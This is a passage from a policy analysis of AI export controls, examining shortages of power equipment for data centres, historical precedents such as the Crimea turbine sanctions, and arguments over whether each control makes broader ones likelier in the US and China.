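An electricity shortage would mainly affect the running of models. *The IEA Weighs in*, a review of a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), quotes the agency's finding that AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference". In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's total.

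### From fuel to chip

Large gas turbines take the longest to get. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Power in Japan supply more than 75% of them (Bigica, 2026, *The Gigawatt Era*). In August their backlogs were 116, 69 and 35 gigawatts (GW) respectively (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). GE Vernova was aiming to produce 20 GW a year, and at that rate its backlog would take nearly six years to fill. Data centres account for about a quarter of Siemens Energy's turbine orders.

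Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again for use. Leading makers of large transformers include Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, South Korea's HD Hyundai Electric and China's TBEA. In mid-2025 American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid, according to Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. pv magazine (2026) reported that the wait for high-capacity units had reached as much as four years by May 2026.

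Not everyone accepts that there is a shortage. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings, and that utilities rarely look beyond their usual suppliers. Tarver earns a margin on such sales, but if he is right, an export control on the leading makers would leave buyers with more alternatives than the waiting lists suggest.

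Switchgear consists of the switches and circuit breakers that direct power around a site and cut it off during a fault. Schneider Electric of France, ABB of Switzerland, Siemens and Eaton are among the main suppliers. The average wait for switchgear in the United States was 44 weeks in mid-2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). Data centres bought less than 2% of all electrical equipment sold in the United States in 2020. Their share rises to as much as 40% by 2030 in the faster of two Wood Mackenzie forecasts summarised by the American Public Power Association.

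Most data centres use diesel generators for backup power. Suppliers include Caterpillar and Cummins in the United States and Rolls-Royce, which makes its large engines in Germany. Buyers of the biggest models commonly waited one to two years in 2025. Cooling equipment comes from a wider group of companies, including Trane, Carrier, Daikin, Vertiv and several Chinese manufacturers. Manufacturers rarely publish the share of their generator or cooling equipment sales that goes to data centres.

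Chinese companies, led by CATL, dominate battery production. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, less than half of what the world's grids added in 2024. AI sites need batteries both to cover power cuts and to handle swings in demand, which can exceed half of a site's rated capacity within a second.

### A one-gigawatt site

Suppose a company wants to build a site that draws 1 GW and generates its own electricity from gas. Based on the power figures in the discussion of the November rule, the site could run about 450,000 Nvidia B200 chips, roughly 1,350 times that rule's threshold.

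The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, or 1.3 to 1.7 GW, to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings. The largest turbines each provide about 600 megawatts (MW) in a combined-cycle plant, which uses the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine. Three of these plants would be enough, and the site could lose one and still run at full power. At the average 2025 construction cost that Bigica gives, $2,157 per kilowatt, 1.3 to 1.7 GW costs $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion.

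The other quantities below are rough estimates based on typical equipment sizes. The number of switchgear units follows the ratio in Wood Mackenzie's forecast, about one unit for every two small transformers.

| Equipment | Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired units | 3 | 600 MW each |
| Large transformers | 11, plus 3 for the generating units and some spares | About 95 MW of usable power each |
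| Small transformers | 350 | About 2.85 MW each |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 175 | One for every two small transformers |
| Diesel generators | 334 | 3 MW each, backing up the whole site |
| Batteries | 83 megawatt-hours | Full power for five minutes while generators start |
| Large chillers | 115 | 7 MW of heat each, with 800 MW coming from the computers |

A company that ordered everything in December 2026 could have its switchgear within about a year and its large transformers between 2029 and the end of 2030. The turbines might not arrive until 2031, so the opening date would depend on them.

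The company could get around this by using smaller machines. Baker Hughes sells a turbine of about 17 MW, and 76 to 100 of these would do the same job less efficiently, but Bigica reports that Baker Hughes has almost no capacity left until after 2028. Other firms are converting retired jet engines into generators. Cost might not deter the buyer, since the IEA expects energy to account for only about 20% of data centre investment up to 2030, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. Wood Mackenzie found that some manufacturers were demanding 20% more for equipment ordered a year earlier, and that the largest data centre companies were willing to pay it.

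### The nearest precedents

*Beyond Chips*, the American Action Forum's July 2026 survey of US controls, covers chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud computing and AI models, along with four bills before Congress. None of these controls or bills deals with power equipment, though governments have restricted trade in it for reasons other than AI.

In 2022 BIS added a gas turbine technology called "pressure gain combustion" to its control list. Fuel burns in pulses or detonations, so pressure rises inside the engine's combustor instead of falling. *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) estimates that this could make turbines more than 10% more efficient, but it gives largely military reasons for the control. For example, a more efficient engine would let an aircraft stay in the air longer.

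The control covers the know-how for developing and making these combustors and does not affect ordinary gas turbines. BIS knew of no engine in production that used the technology. General Electric's demonstration project, partly or wholly funded by the US government, was due to run until September 2026, according to NETL's *Fiscal Year 2025 Advanced Turbines Peer Review Overview Report* (2025). The control has therefore probably had no effect on any country's electricity supply.

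The control on turbine technology is still a useful legal precedent. BIS relied on the section of ECRA about emerging technologies, which the Commerce Department also cited in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Before BIS imposed the turbine control, several departments had reviewed the case and the Wassenaar members had agreed to the control.

Sanctions on Russia tested controls on the turbines themselves. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the EU banned companies from supplying energy technology there. Siemens sold four large turbines to a Russian company, Technopromexport, for a power station at Taman in southern Russia. In July 2017 Siemens confirmed that all four had gone to Crimea, as DW reported in *Siemens sells Russia firm over turbine scandal* (2017). The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group says that people had warned Siemens since June 2015 about the plan to send them there.

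Moving the turbines to Crimea broke the terms of the sale, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Russia Sanctions*. Siemens offered to buy them back and also sued, but a Moscow court dismissed the lawsuit. The EU sanctioned three more Russians and three companies. In December 2018 Technopromexport asked to delay the official launch of the two Crimean power stations until the spring, partly because of trouble getting key equipment, The Moscow Times (2018) reported. Both were running by March 2019, with a combined planned capacity of about 940 MW, nearly enough for the site in the example.

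The sanctions had more effect on maintenance. Officials in occupied Crimea now admit that they cannot repair foreign-made power equipment and that the peninsula could face a chronic electricity shortage by 2031, according to Euromaidan Press' *Sanctions are working*.

Russia as a whole lost its supply of Siemens and General Electric turbines after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Replacement of General Electric Turbines in Russia Stalls* (2026), from the Russian site www1.ru, reports that the two companies' machines provide about 10% of Russia's generating capacity and that delivery of four replacements has been delayed. One Russian manufacturer, the United Engine Corporation, planned to deliver only two of its large GTD-110M turbines in late 2025 and three more by 2028, according to www1.ru's *Россия ускоряет выпуск мощных турбин ГТД-110М* (2025). Power companies could also buy from China at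 a much higher price. In September 2025 Iran delivered a turbine to replace sanctioned Siemens equipment, according to *Iran delivers high efficiency gas turbines to Russia* (Aris, 2025). The Iranian model is derived from the same Siemens design as the turbines in Crimea.

These losses have not caused a general power shortage. Russia's grid operator forecasts a possible deficit of 1.6 GW by 2030, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia faces possible power shortage due to the impact of sanctions*. That is less than 1% of the country's generating capacity, but it would matter a great deal to anyone planning a large data centre there.

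The United States has also restricted purchases of foreign grid equipment, though this is not an export control. In May 2020 President Trump signed an order that let the Energy Department block equipment from "foreign adversaries", mainly because officials feared that hidden components could help China sabotage the grid. In December the department barred utilities that serve important military sites from buying certain Chinese equipment. President Biden suspended the order on his first day in office, and the department withdrew its ban in April 2021. The order made utilities more wary of Chinese suppliers, but it was in force too briefly to change much else.

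### China, the Gulf and Southeast Asia

A ban on gas turbine exports would barely affect China's power supply. China had nearly 3,900 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, and only about 164 GW of it ran on gas. In *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, Luckow (2026) puts gas at 3.2% of Chinese electricity generation and forecasts 3.8% in 2035. China added more than 400 GW of wind and solar power in 2025, and it can build more coal plants when it needs steady power.

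China also makes its own transformers, switchgear and batteries, and exports large quantities of all three. Feith (2026), a former US official, told a Senate committee in June that China has "enormous energy resources" and that computing power is likely to be decisive in its competition with the United States.

The Gulf states are more exposed because they generate most of their electricity from gas. Luckow expects gas capacity in the Middle East to grow from 385 GW in 2025 to 530 GW in 2035. Saudi Arabia has factories that assemble large turbines, but the American and German makers own them or supply the technology they depend on. If the United States, Germany and Japan all refused to sell, the region would struggle to replace the nearly 15 GW of gas capacity it is expected to add each year.

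If a Gulf government were refused turbines, it could still give a data centre priority over other electricity users, or buy solar panels and batteries from China. The state-owned company Masdar is building 5.2 GW of solar capacity and 19 GWh of batteries in Abu Dhabi to provide 1 GW around the clock, with Chinese companies supplying the main equipment. A refusal would therefore make power more expensive for Gulf data centres and encourage the region to buy more from China.

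Southeast Asia is also vulnerable. Developers plan more than 6 GW of data centres in the region, with Malaysia growing fastest, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. Luckow expects Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam to add about 20 GW of gas capacity by 2030, while Singapore and Thailand retire almost 7 GW. These countries import their large turbines but can easily get transformers and batteries from China. New factories and households are also raising their electricity demand, so a broad refusal to supply power equipment would do much of its damage outside AI.

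### American dependence on foreign equipment

The United States would be in a weak position if other countries restricted exports of electrical equipment to it. Wood Mackenzie estimates that imports provided 80% of its supply of large transformers in 2025. Its imports of transformers, switchgear and lithium-ion batteries rose from $33.2 billion in 2020 to $77.1 billion in 2025, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*.

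The coalition, which campaigns for tariffs, calculates that China's direct share of American transformer imports fell from 27% to 10%. If the share is the same for large units, China directly provides about 8% of the American supply. The real figure may be higher, because Chinese transformer exports to Vietnam and Thailand rose sharply alongside those countries' exports to the United States. Ground News' *Report Finds US AI Data Centers Rely on Chinese Power Gear* gives a more alarming figure of more than 8,000 "high-power" Chinese transformers in 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in 2022. The count is so high that the definition probably includes fairly small units.

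Batteries are a bigger weakness for the United States. China supplied 59% of American lithium-ion battery imports in 2025 and makes 99% of the world's cathode material for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the type that most large storage projects use. China also refines 95% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some of the most efficient power electronics. According to the IEA, data centres' demand for gallium in 2030 could equal up to 10% of today's world production.

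China has shown that it is willing to restrict such exports. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for high-energy batteries, several battery materials and the machines that make them. Most batteries in data centres store too little energy per kilogram to be affected, but the rules covered iron phosphate cathode material, which American battery factories need. A separate rule on rare earth metals called for case-by-case review of exports for AI research with potential military uses. In November China suspended both sets of rules for a year as part of a trade truce. The rare earth rule comes closest to an export control on physical supplies that mentions AI, but it concerned raw materials and research, not power for data centres.

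South Korea and Mexico supply many of the transformers the United States imports and have little reason to stop. American production is also growing. Hitachi Energy plans to finish a large transformer factory in Virginia by 2028, and Siemens Energy expects to start production in North Carolina in early 2027. Until these factories are running, if the United States and China restricted exports of power equipment to each other, AI deployment would probably slow more in the United States than in China, because China barely needs American turbines and the United States relies heavily on Chinese batteries.

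### Power as a lever

Much of this equipment would still be easier to control than chips. Three companies in allied countries dominate the market for large turbines. These turbines weigh hundreds of tonnes, which makes them hard to smuggle, and the IEA can follow the construction of on-site gas plants from satellite images. A buyer who loses a place in the queue may wait five years for another. The makers also keep some influence after the sale, because their turbines need regular inspections and specialised parts.

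However, a control on new equipment would leave existing power stations running, and most data centres connect to a grid that already has many of them. AI companies can also do more with the same electricity. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, although newer uses such as agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

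Export controls on turbines, like those on chips, would do little to slow AI worldwide. Manufacturers have already sold their output for years ahead, so another customer would buy any turbine they could not ship to Saudi Arabia.

The most serious objection to export controls on electrical equipment is that they would harm buyers unconnected to AI. About three quarters of Siemens Energy's turbine orders have no direct link to data centres. *The IEA Weighs in* notes that data centres account for less than 10% of the expected growth in global electricity demand to 2030. A transformer works the same way whether it supplies a hospital, a housing estate or an AI data centre, so an export official cannot tell from its design which of these it will serve.

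### Conditions limited to data centres

A government could try to avoid this harm with an end-use condition, which would let exporters sell turbines and transformers freely unless they knew the equipment would power a large AI data centre. Chip suppliers face a similar question about what their customers will do under the November rule.

This condition could work for a power plant on the data centre's site, because the exporter would know the address and inspectors could see whether the plant supplied anything else. But only 5.6 GW of on-site capacity is under construction at data centres, nearly all of it in the United States, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. The condition would therefore be easiest to enforce in the United States, where US export law does not apply.

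An export condition on how a turbine's power is used would fail on an ordinary grid. Suppose a Malaysian utility buys a 600 MW generating unit and promises to use it only for homes and hospitals. It can keep that promise and send 600 MW from its older plants to a new data centre. To prevent this, the exporting government would have to limit the total amount of electricity that Malaysian data centres could use. Malaysia would have to agree to the limit and measure the data centres' electricity use, in which case it could limit them directly, without any control on turbines.

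Enforcement would also have to last as long as the equipment runs, which is decades. In Crimea the buyer broke its promise within about a year of delivery. Siemens could have threatened to stop servicing a power station in such a case, but if the station also supplied a city, stopping would cause the harm that the condition was meant to avoid.

A narrower control could cover the power units and coolant pumps made for AI server racks, which few buyers outside AI want. By 2027 a single rack, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Such racks need liquid cooling, and data centres are starting to supply them with high-voltage direct current. Refusing to export this equipment would have little effect on hospitals, homes or other users outside the industry, but Chinese companies make both products, so most buyers could find another supplier.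 An exporting government would usually gain more by attaching the same condition to the chips in the rack, which are much harder to replace.

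## Arguments over the precedent that wider controls set

No government has yet restricted power equipment to limit AI, but the reasons American officials gave for controlling rented chips and model access would support that step too. Much of the debate over wider controls is therefore about the later restrictions that each one would help the United States and other governments justify.

### Treating equivalent access alike

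The argument for extending controls to rented computing power is that it matters little to a Chinese developer whether the chips it uses are in Shenzhen or Osaka. If the United States blocks only purchases, the developer rents instead, so American companies lose sales and China still gets the computing power. BIS relied on this reasoning in November, when it called its rule on rentals "a logical extension of existing controls". Companies based in China already needed a licence to buy the same chips.

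Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get round any single point of control. It suggests governing AI in layers, which could include computing thresholds for training and controls on access to inference. In Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended his company's position as consistent, saying it was asking for the same restriction on chips and was "doing this at every layer of stack".

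Someone who wants the same rules for buying and renting chips could also argue for loosening the rules on buying, which the Trump administration did for the H200. Buying and renting can also carry different risks even when the access looks equivalent to the customer, because a supplier can end a rental but cannot take back a chip it has sold.

This difference is a separate argument for controlling services. If BIS wrongly cuts off a model, it can restore access within days, as it did with Fable 5, so it can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a permanent control. But officials will be more tempted to use a control they can easily undo, and customers who have lost a service once have to plan for losing it again.

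### Slowing down at home

People who want the United States to slow its own AI development make another argument for wider controls. AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that this could make AI advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

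Rhodium Group links export controls to speed limits on AI by reasoning that if the technology is dangerous enough to need such limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. Amodei had given rough figures in an interview with ChinaTalk, saying that if the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe. He thought export controls were probably the best way to create such a lead, but added that the effort might be futile.

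Controls on inference matter to this argument as much as controls on training. AI agents need chips for inference to write code and run experiments, so a shortage would also slow AI research.

The American lead may be too short for the plan to work. By the estimates discussed earlier, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so a six-month slowdown would use up most or all of the lead. These estimates compare released models, so they could understate the lead. Even so, Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", which is more time than the United States could safely give up alone. His argument therefore depends on an agreement with China, and export controls can at best provide time to reach one.

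Export controls also do nothing to make American companies use their lead to work on safety rather than to build stronger models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) addresses this by proposing legislation with speed limits and mandatory testing. Without such a law, wider controls would increase the United States' lead without slowing American companies down.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the call to slow the AI race because of who is making it. Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that hold others back. This interest does not make Amodei's argument wrong, but it is a good reason to let someone other than the leading companies set the limits.

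### Where the reasoning could lead

In law, officials usually have to justify their actions, and *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on legal theory, starts its account of slippery slopes from these justifications. BIS's narrow reason for the November rule is that companies that cannot freely buy advanced chips should not be able to rent thousands of them. The same reason can be stated more broadly, as a principle that rivals should not benefit from American technology that might make them stronger. That principle would also justify controls on API access, programming tools, gas turbines and the education of foreign engineers.

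The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill in Congress, would have let BIS require licences to export AI systems that "could foreseeably be modified" to do dangerous things. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that this wording might cover face recognition in airports and shops. It also warned that, together with the Remote Access Security Act, the bill would make universities get licences before foreign students could use certain chips, models and cloud services.

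Officials have already applied controls aimed at China to other countries. The June order cut off allies along with everyone else, and the November rule requires licences for shipments to Thailand, a US treaty ally. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises the concern that a government can use access restrictions as political leverage over its own AI industry. The June letter made this hard to rule out. It was still private when Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* appeared, and people knew its reasons mostly at second hand. An unexplained order is an awkward precedent because nobody can tell which cases its reasoning excludes.

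The US government could go further and restrict which models Americans may use. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports from July 2026 that it was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to officials to defend access to these models, and Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a joint statement in favour of open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Limits on domestic use would need different legal powers from export controls, but officials could justify them with much the same fears about China.

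Supporters of wider controls can reply that every law requires someone to decide what it covers, and that fear of bad decisions later is a poor reason to reject a good control. Whether this reply works depends on who will make those later decisions.

### How one control makes the next likelier

Volokh, a law professor, says in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) that there is a slippery slope whenever a decision you like makes it materially more likely that other people will make a decision you oppose. This can happen even when the two decisions are easy to tell apart, if later voters, legislators or judges won't care about the difference. Volokh did not look closely at executive agencies, which imposed most of the AI controls, but thought much of the analysis might apply to them.

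The record since 2022 runs in both directions:

| Control | Announced | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | October 2022 | Tightened in 2023 and 2024, partly loosened for the H200 in 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | Still in force |
| Chips and some model weights worldwide | January 2025 | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 |
| Nvidia's H20 | April 2025 | Reversed after three months |
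| Companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List | September 2025 | Suspended for a year after six weeks |
| Access to two Anthropic models | June 2026 | Lifted after 18 days |
| Rented computing power | November 2026 | In force |

One of Volokh's mechanisms, the need for enforcement, fits this record well. Volokh illustrates it with an imaginary vote on marijuana, in which any change needs 55% support. A strictly enforced ban would get only 50% if proposed at the start, but a lightly enforced ban gets 60% and passes. Strict enforcement then gets 60% too, largely because a fifth of voters would rather have no ban but hate to see people ignore an existing one.

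AI controls have expanded in a similar way. Each time Nvidia designed a chip to fall just below the limits, first the A800 and then the H20, the government extended its controls to cover it. When Chinese companies turned to renting chips through the cloud, the House voted to let BIS control that too. Some members who voted for the bill might never have supported controls on cloud computing without the existing chip controls.

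A control can also make the next one easier to impose, by giving officials information, experience or legal tools. For years BIS had used private letters to stop particular chip sales, so it had a tool ready when officials wanted to stop Fable 5. The November rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, and Anthropic's privacy policy now allows it to collect data on nationality. A future government that wanted to license API access would have less work to do. But the Commerce Department never finished its 2024 rule on identifying foreign cloud customers, which would have done much more to make later controls easier.

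Volokh also suggests that people treat an existing law as evidence that its purpose is sound, especially when the subject is complicated and they trust the institution that made the law. BIS encourages this reasoning with the phrase "logical extension", which takes the earlier controls as given. The June order had nearly the opposite effect, drawing criticism from think tanks on the left and right. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* called the existing rules "wholly inadequate" and argued for legislation instead of improvised export controls.

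People may ignore a series of small changes that they would have resisted as one large change. The November rule makes this possible, because the Secretary of Commerce can add countries one at a time to the list of five. But gradual change does not explain the June order, which jumped from controlling chips to controlling the use of a model by every foreigner in the world.

Export controls can change who has a reason to oppose later ones. Anthropic gave up its Chinese-owned customers in 2025, so a government ban on serving them would now cost it little and might hurt competitors that still do. American cloud companies benefit from their exemption in the five countries and will probably want to keep the licence requirement for everyone else. By contrast, the 25% tariff on H200 sales gives the US government a reason to let those sales continue.

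Volokh's last mechanism is political momentum, in which a movement that wins one vote looks more likely to win the next. Support for export controls grew in November 2026, but mainly because of the scandal over Nvidia, so the growth is weak evidence about the effect of precedent.

Four of the seven controls in the table did not last. Each had imposed large costs on American companies or allies, or had provoked China. The slippery slope is therefore real, but governments do reverse course when enough powerful people object. They have been slower to give up the underlying powers. BIS withdrew the June order without conceding that it had exceeded its authority, and no court has ruled on the question.

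### What China copied, and what it was already doing

A precedent can also spread abroad. Potkin (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, reported for Reuters on 7 July that China's commerce ministry had held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others over the previous month about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, wrote that such limits would mirror Washington's recent moves.

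The June order probably did not prompt all of this, because some of it came earlier. Compliance Week notes that China set its rules for releasing AI models in 2023. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China. In May, Chinese legal experts proposed barring the public release of the most sensitive models or restricting them to domestic use. New rules on overseas deals followed in early June, before Lutnick's letter. Potkin dates the meetings only to "over the past month", so they too may have begun before the letter.

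Potkin's sources also said that Chinese officials feared Washington might use Mythos against China. Because this fear was about the model itself, they would have had it even if the United States had never restricted foreign access. The June order may have strengthened the case for Chinese controls or sped them up, but Potkin's account does not show that it started them.

On 16 October China published a draft. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a model would need a licence if it meets any one of three tests:

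- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters (weights).
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public tests at the time of export.

The draft also covers advanced agents, AI chip design at 14 nanometres or below, and the technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. It would ban all exports of models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service.

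However, the ministry says the controls on model exports do not cover offering a restricted model to foreigners through an API, app or website. A company would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's machines. Models that are already public are exempt. New open-weight releases would need a licence, although the ministry lists them among the cases for automatic licensing. Moonshot, for example, would need one to publish another model as large as Kimi K3. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. MiniMax said a week later that it had registered some of its models.

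China's draft therefore does roughly the reverse of the June order, which restricted use of the models over the internet. It looks more like the AI Diffusion Rule and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, which suggests that China borrowed from the rule but doesn't prove it. The ministry says the changes are routine and not aimed at any country. They would barely limit foreign use of Chinese AI for now, but would make it easier to limit later, because more foreign users would depend on a service that China could switch off.

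Some Chinese restrictions are much clearer cases of retaliation. In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business, China added recommendation algorithms to the same export list. In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day after BIS announced its controls on memory and chipmaking equipment.

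China's rare earth rules of October 2025 retaliated against American export controls and also imitated them. China announced the rules ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to companies owned by firms on the Entity List. They covered foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, closely following American rules on foreign products. Chinese officials had probably prepared them earlier, since ten days is very little time to write such detailed rules. But the two governments suspended their measures together that November, which is good evidence that each was responding to the other.

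### Independent supplies elsewhere

Countries without leading AI companies can respond differently, by depending less on American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that after the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. They compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny access to it afterwards. Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

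Most of the large AI programmes that people now cite as reactions to the June 2026 order began before it. In February 2025, the European Union announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and Britain set up its Sovereign AI Unit in 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, which placed much of the world in a second tier, may have influenced some of these decisions. The June order can at most have made governments keener to continue.

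CEPA, a think tank, says European and Asian customers are now looking for "less erratic" suppliers, and the Stimson Center expects some countries to choose Chinese AI. Both claims are plausible, but neither organization gives a count of customers who switched because of the order, and Chinese models were already attracting users because they were cheap.

Few of the programmes would make a country independent. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national projects in which about 70% have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The EU plans four or five sites with about 100,000 AI chips each, all imported, while a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 550,000. Most countries can realistically get enough computing power to run open-weight models for hospitals, utilities and government offices. That would still reduce the effect of an American cut-off, so a government that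 often cuts off access will find it less useful each time.

### Controls and a worldwide agreement

Some people want controls on computing power as part of a worldwide safety regime. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses an international registry of AI chips, and chips that would start a large training run only if several parties agreed. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, published a much stricter draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. People could keep using existing AI systems, so inspectors would need to tell training from inference.

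Unlike BIS's rules, a treaty like this would bind American companies as well as Chinese ones. That difference makes it hard for China to see the rules as safety measures, especially when American supporters also describe them as a way to win. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI and credits export controls with protecting their advantage in computing power. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the controls since 2022 as a policy of slowing China down. The two accounts differ on whether the policy is wise but largely agree on its aim.

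Export controls can also displace safety as a topic in US-China talks on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, those talks had mostly been about chips for the past year. The author, who has taken part in unofficial meetings between the two sides, adds that they mean different things by "AI safety". Chinese participants were still mainly concerned with issues such as content rules, model registration and the American chip restrictions.

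Supporters reply that controls give the United States something to trade. The truce of November 2025 shows that both governments will exchange one restriction for another. The controls have not prevented all cooperation either, since the White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* presents the dialogue between the two governments as a way out of the conflict over models. But a hotline is far easier to agree on than a limit on computing power. Controls are also useful in bargaining only if the United States is willing to give some of them up. Amodei wants to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which leaves open what China would get in return.

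The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is one possible model. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. A similar AI agreement could offer chips to countries that let inspectors count the chips and check how they are used. Controls on chipmaking equipment fit this plan fairly well because they limit how many chips are made outside the shared supply chain. Refusing to sell finished chips fits less well because it encourages China to make its own, and inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories as well as Nvidia's sales records.

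Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States can regulate it better at home. Domestic rules would also strengthen the US position in negotiations, since China has little reason to accept limits that American companies do not face.

### Limits on the next control

Volokh points out that people sometimes reject a sensible measure only because they fear what will follow. A firm limit can therefore help supporters of a control as well as its opponents. The Remote Access Security Act is a good example, because some people who would accept a power over rented chips worry that the House text also covers ordinary software. The main proposals for limiting such powers would have affected the two 2026 controls quite differently:

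| Limit | June order on models | November rule on renting |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Would probably have blocked it | Already has one for computing power |
| Named end uses | Would have narrowed it to hacking help | Hard to apply to rented machines |
| Expiry date | Little effect, as it lasted 18 days | Would force a review |
| Judicial review | Could have tested its legal basis | Could test the threat to existing services |
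| Allied consent | Would probably have blocked it | Might have removed the five-country requirement |

A capability threshold works best if it also takes into account what people can already get elsewhere. Anthropic says weaker models could do everything that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. If so, the June order would have failed such a test. The AI Diffusion Rule applied a version of this test by exempting weaker closed models. Fixed numerical thresholds go out of date, as the old limits on computers did. China's top-ten test avoids this problem, but some models will always rank in the top ten, however harmless they are.

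Limiting controls to named uses avoids restricting customers who pose no risk, such as a hospital or a translator. The American Action Forum recommends a similar approach for AI exports. This approach suits API access better than rented machines, because a provider renting out machines often cannot see what the customer is running. For rented machines, a limit based on the customer's identity and the amount of computing power is more practical.

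An expiry date makes officials defend a control again after the emergency has passed, but controls can outlast it. The main US export control statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the regulations going under emergency powers until Congress passed ECRA in 2018. The ten-year limit in the Senate's Remote Access Security Act could be bypassed in the same way. A short limit on private letters would probably be more useful. If each letter expired after 30 days unless BIS published a rule, the government could still act within hours but would soon have to explain its decision.

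Judicial review would let companies challenge a letter that exceeds the law, but Congress would first have to remove ECRA's exemption. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and a ruling in its favour would strengthen the precedent. Judges would also need to act much faster than usual, since the June order ended a week after Legion sued.

Allied consent would address most of the foreign objections. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies for customers who lose access. Agreement among suppliers also makes a control harder to evade, as the Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chipmaking equipment show. But reaching agreement takes time, and a large group can easily fail to do so. The Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block its decisions. A requirement to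 consult only the few countries that make the controlled item, with an exception for short emergencies, would be easier to meet.
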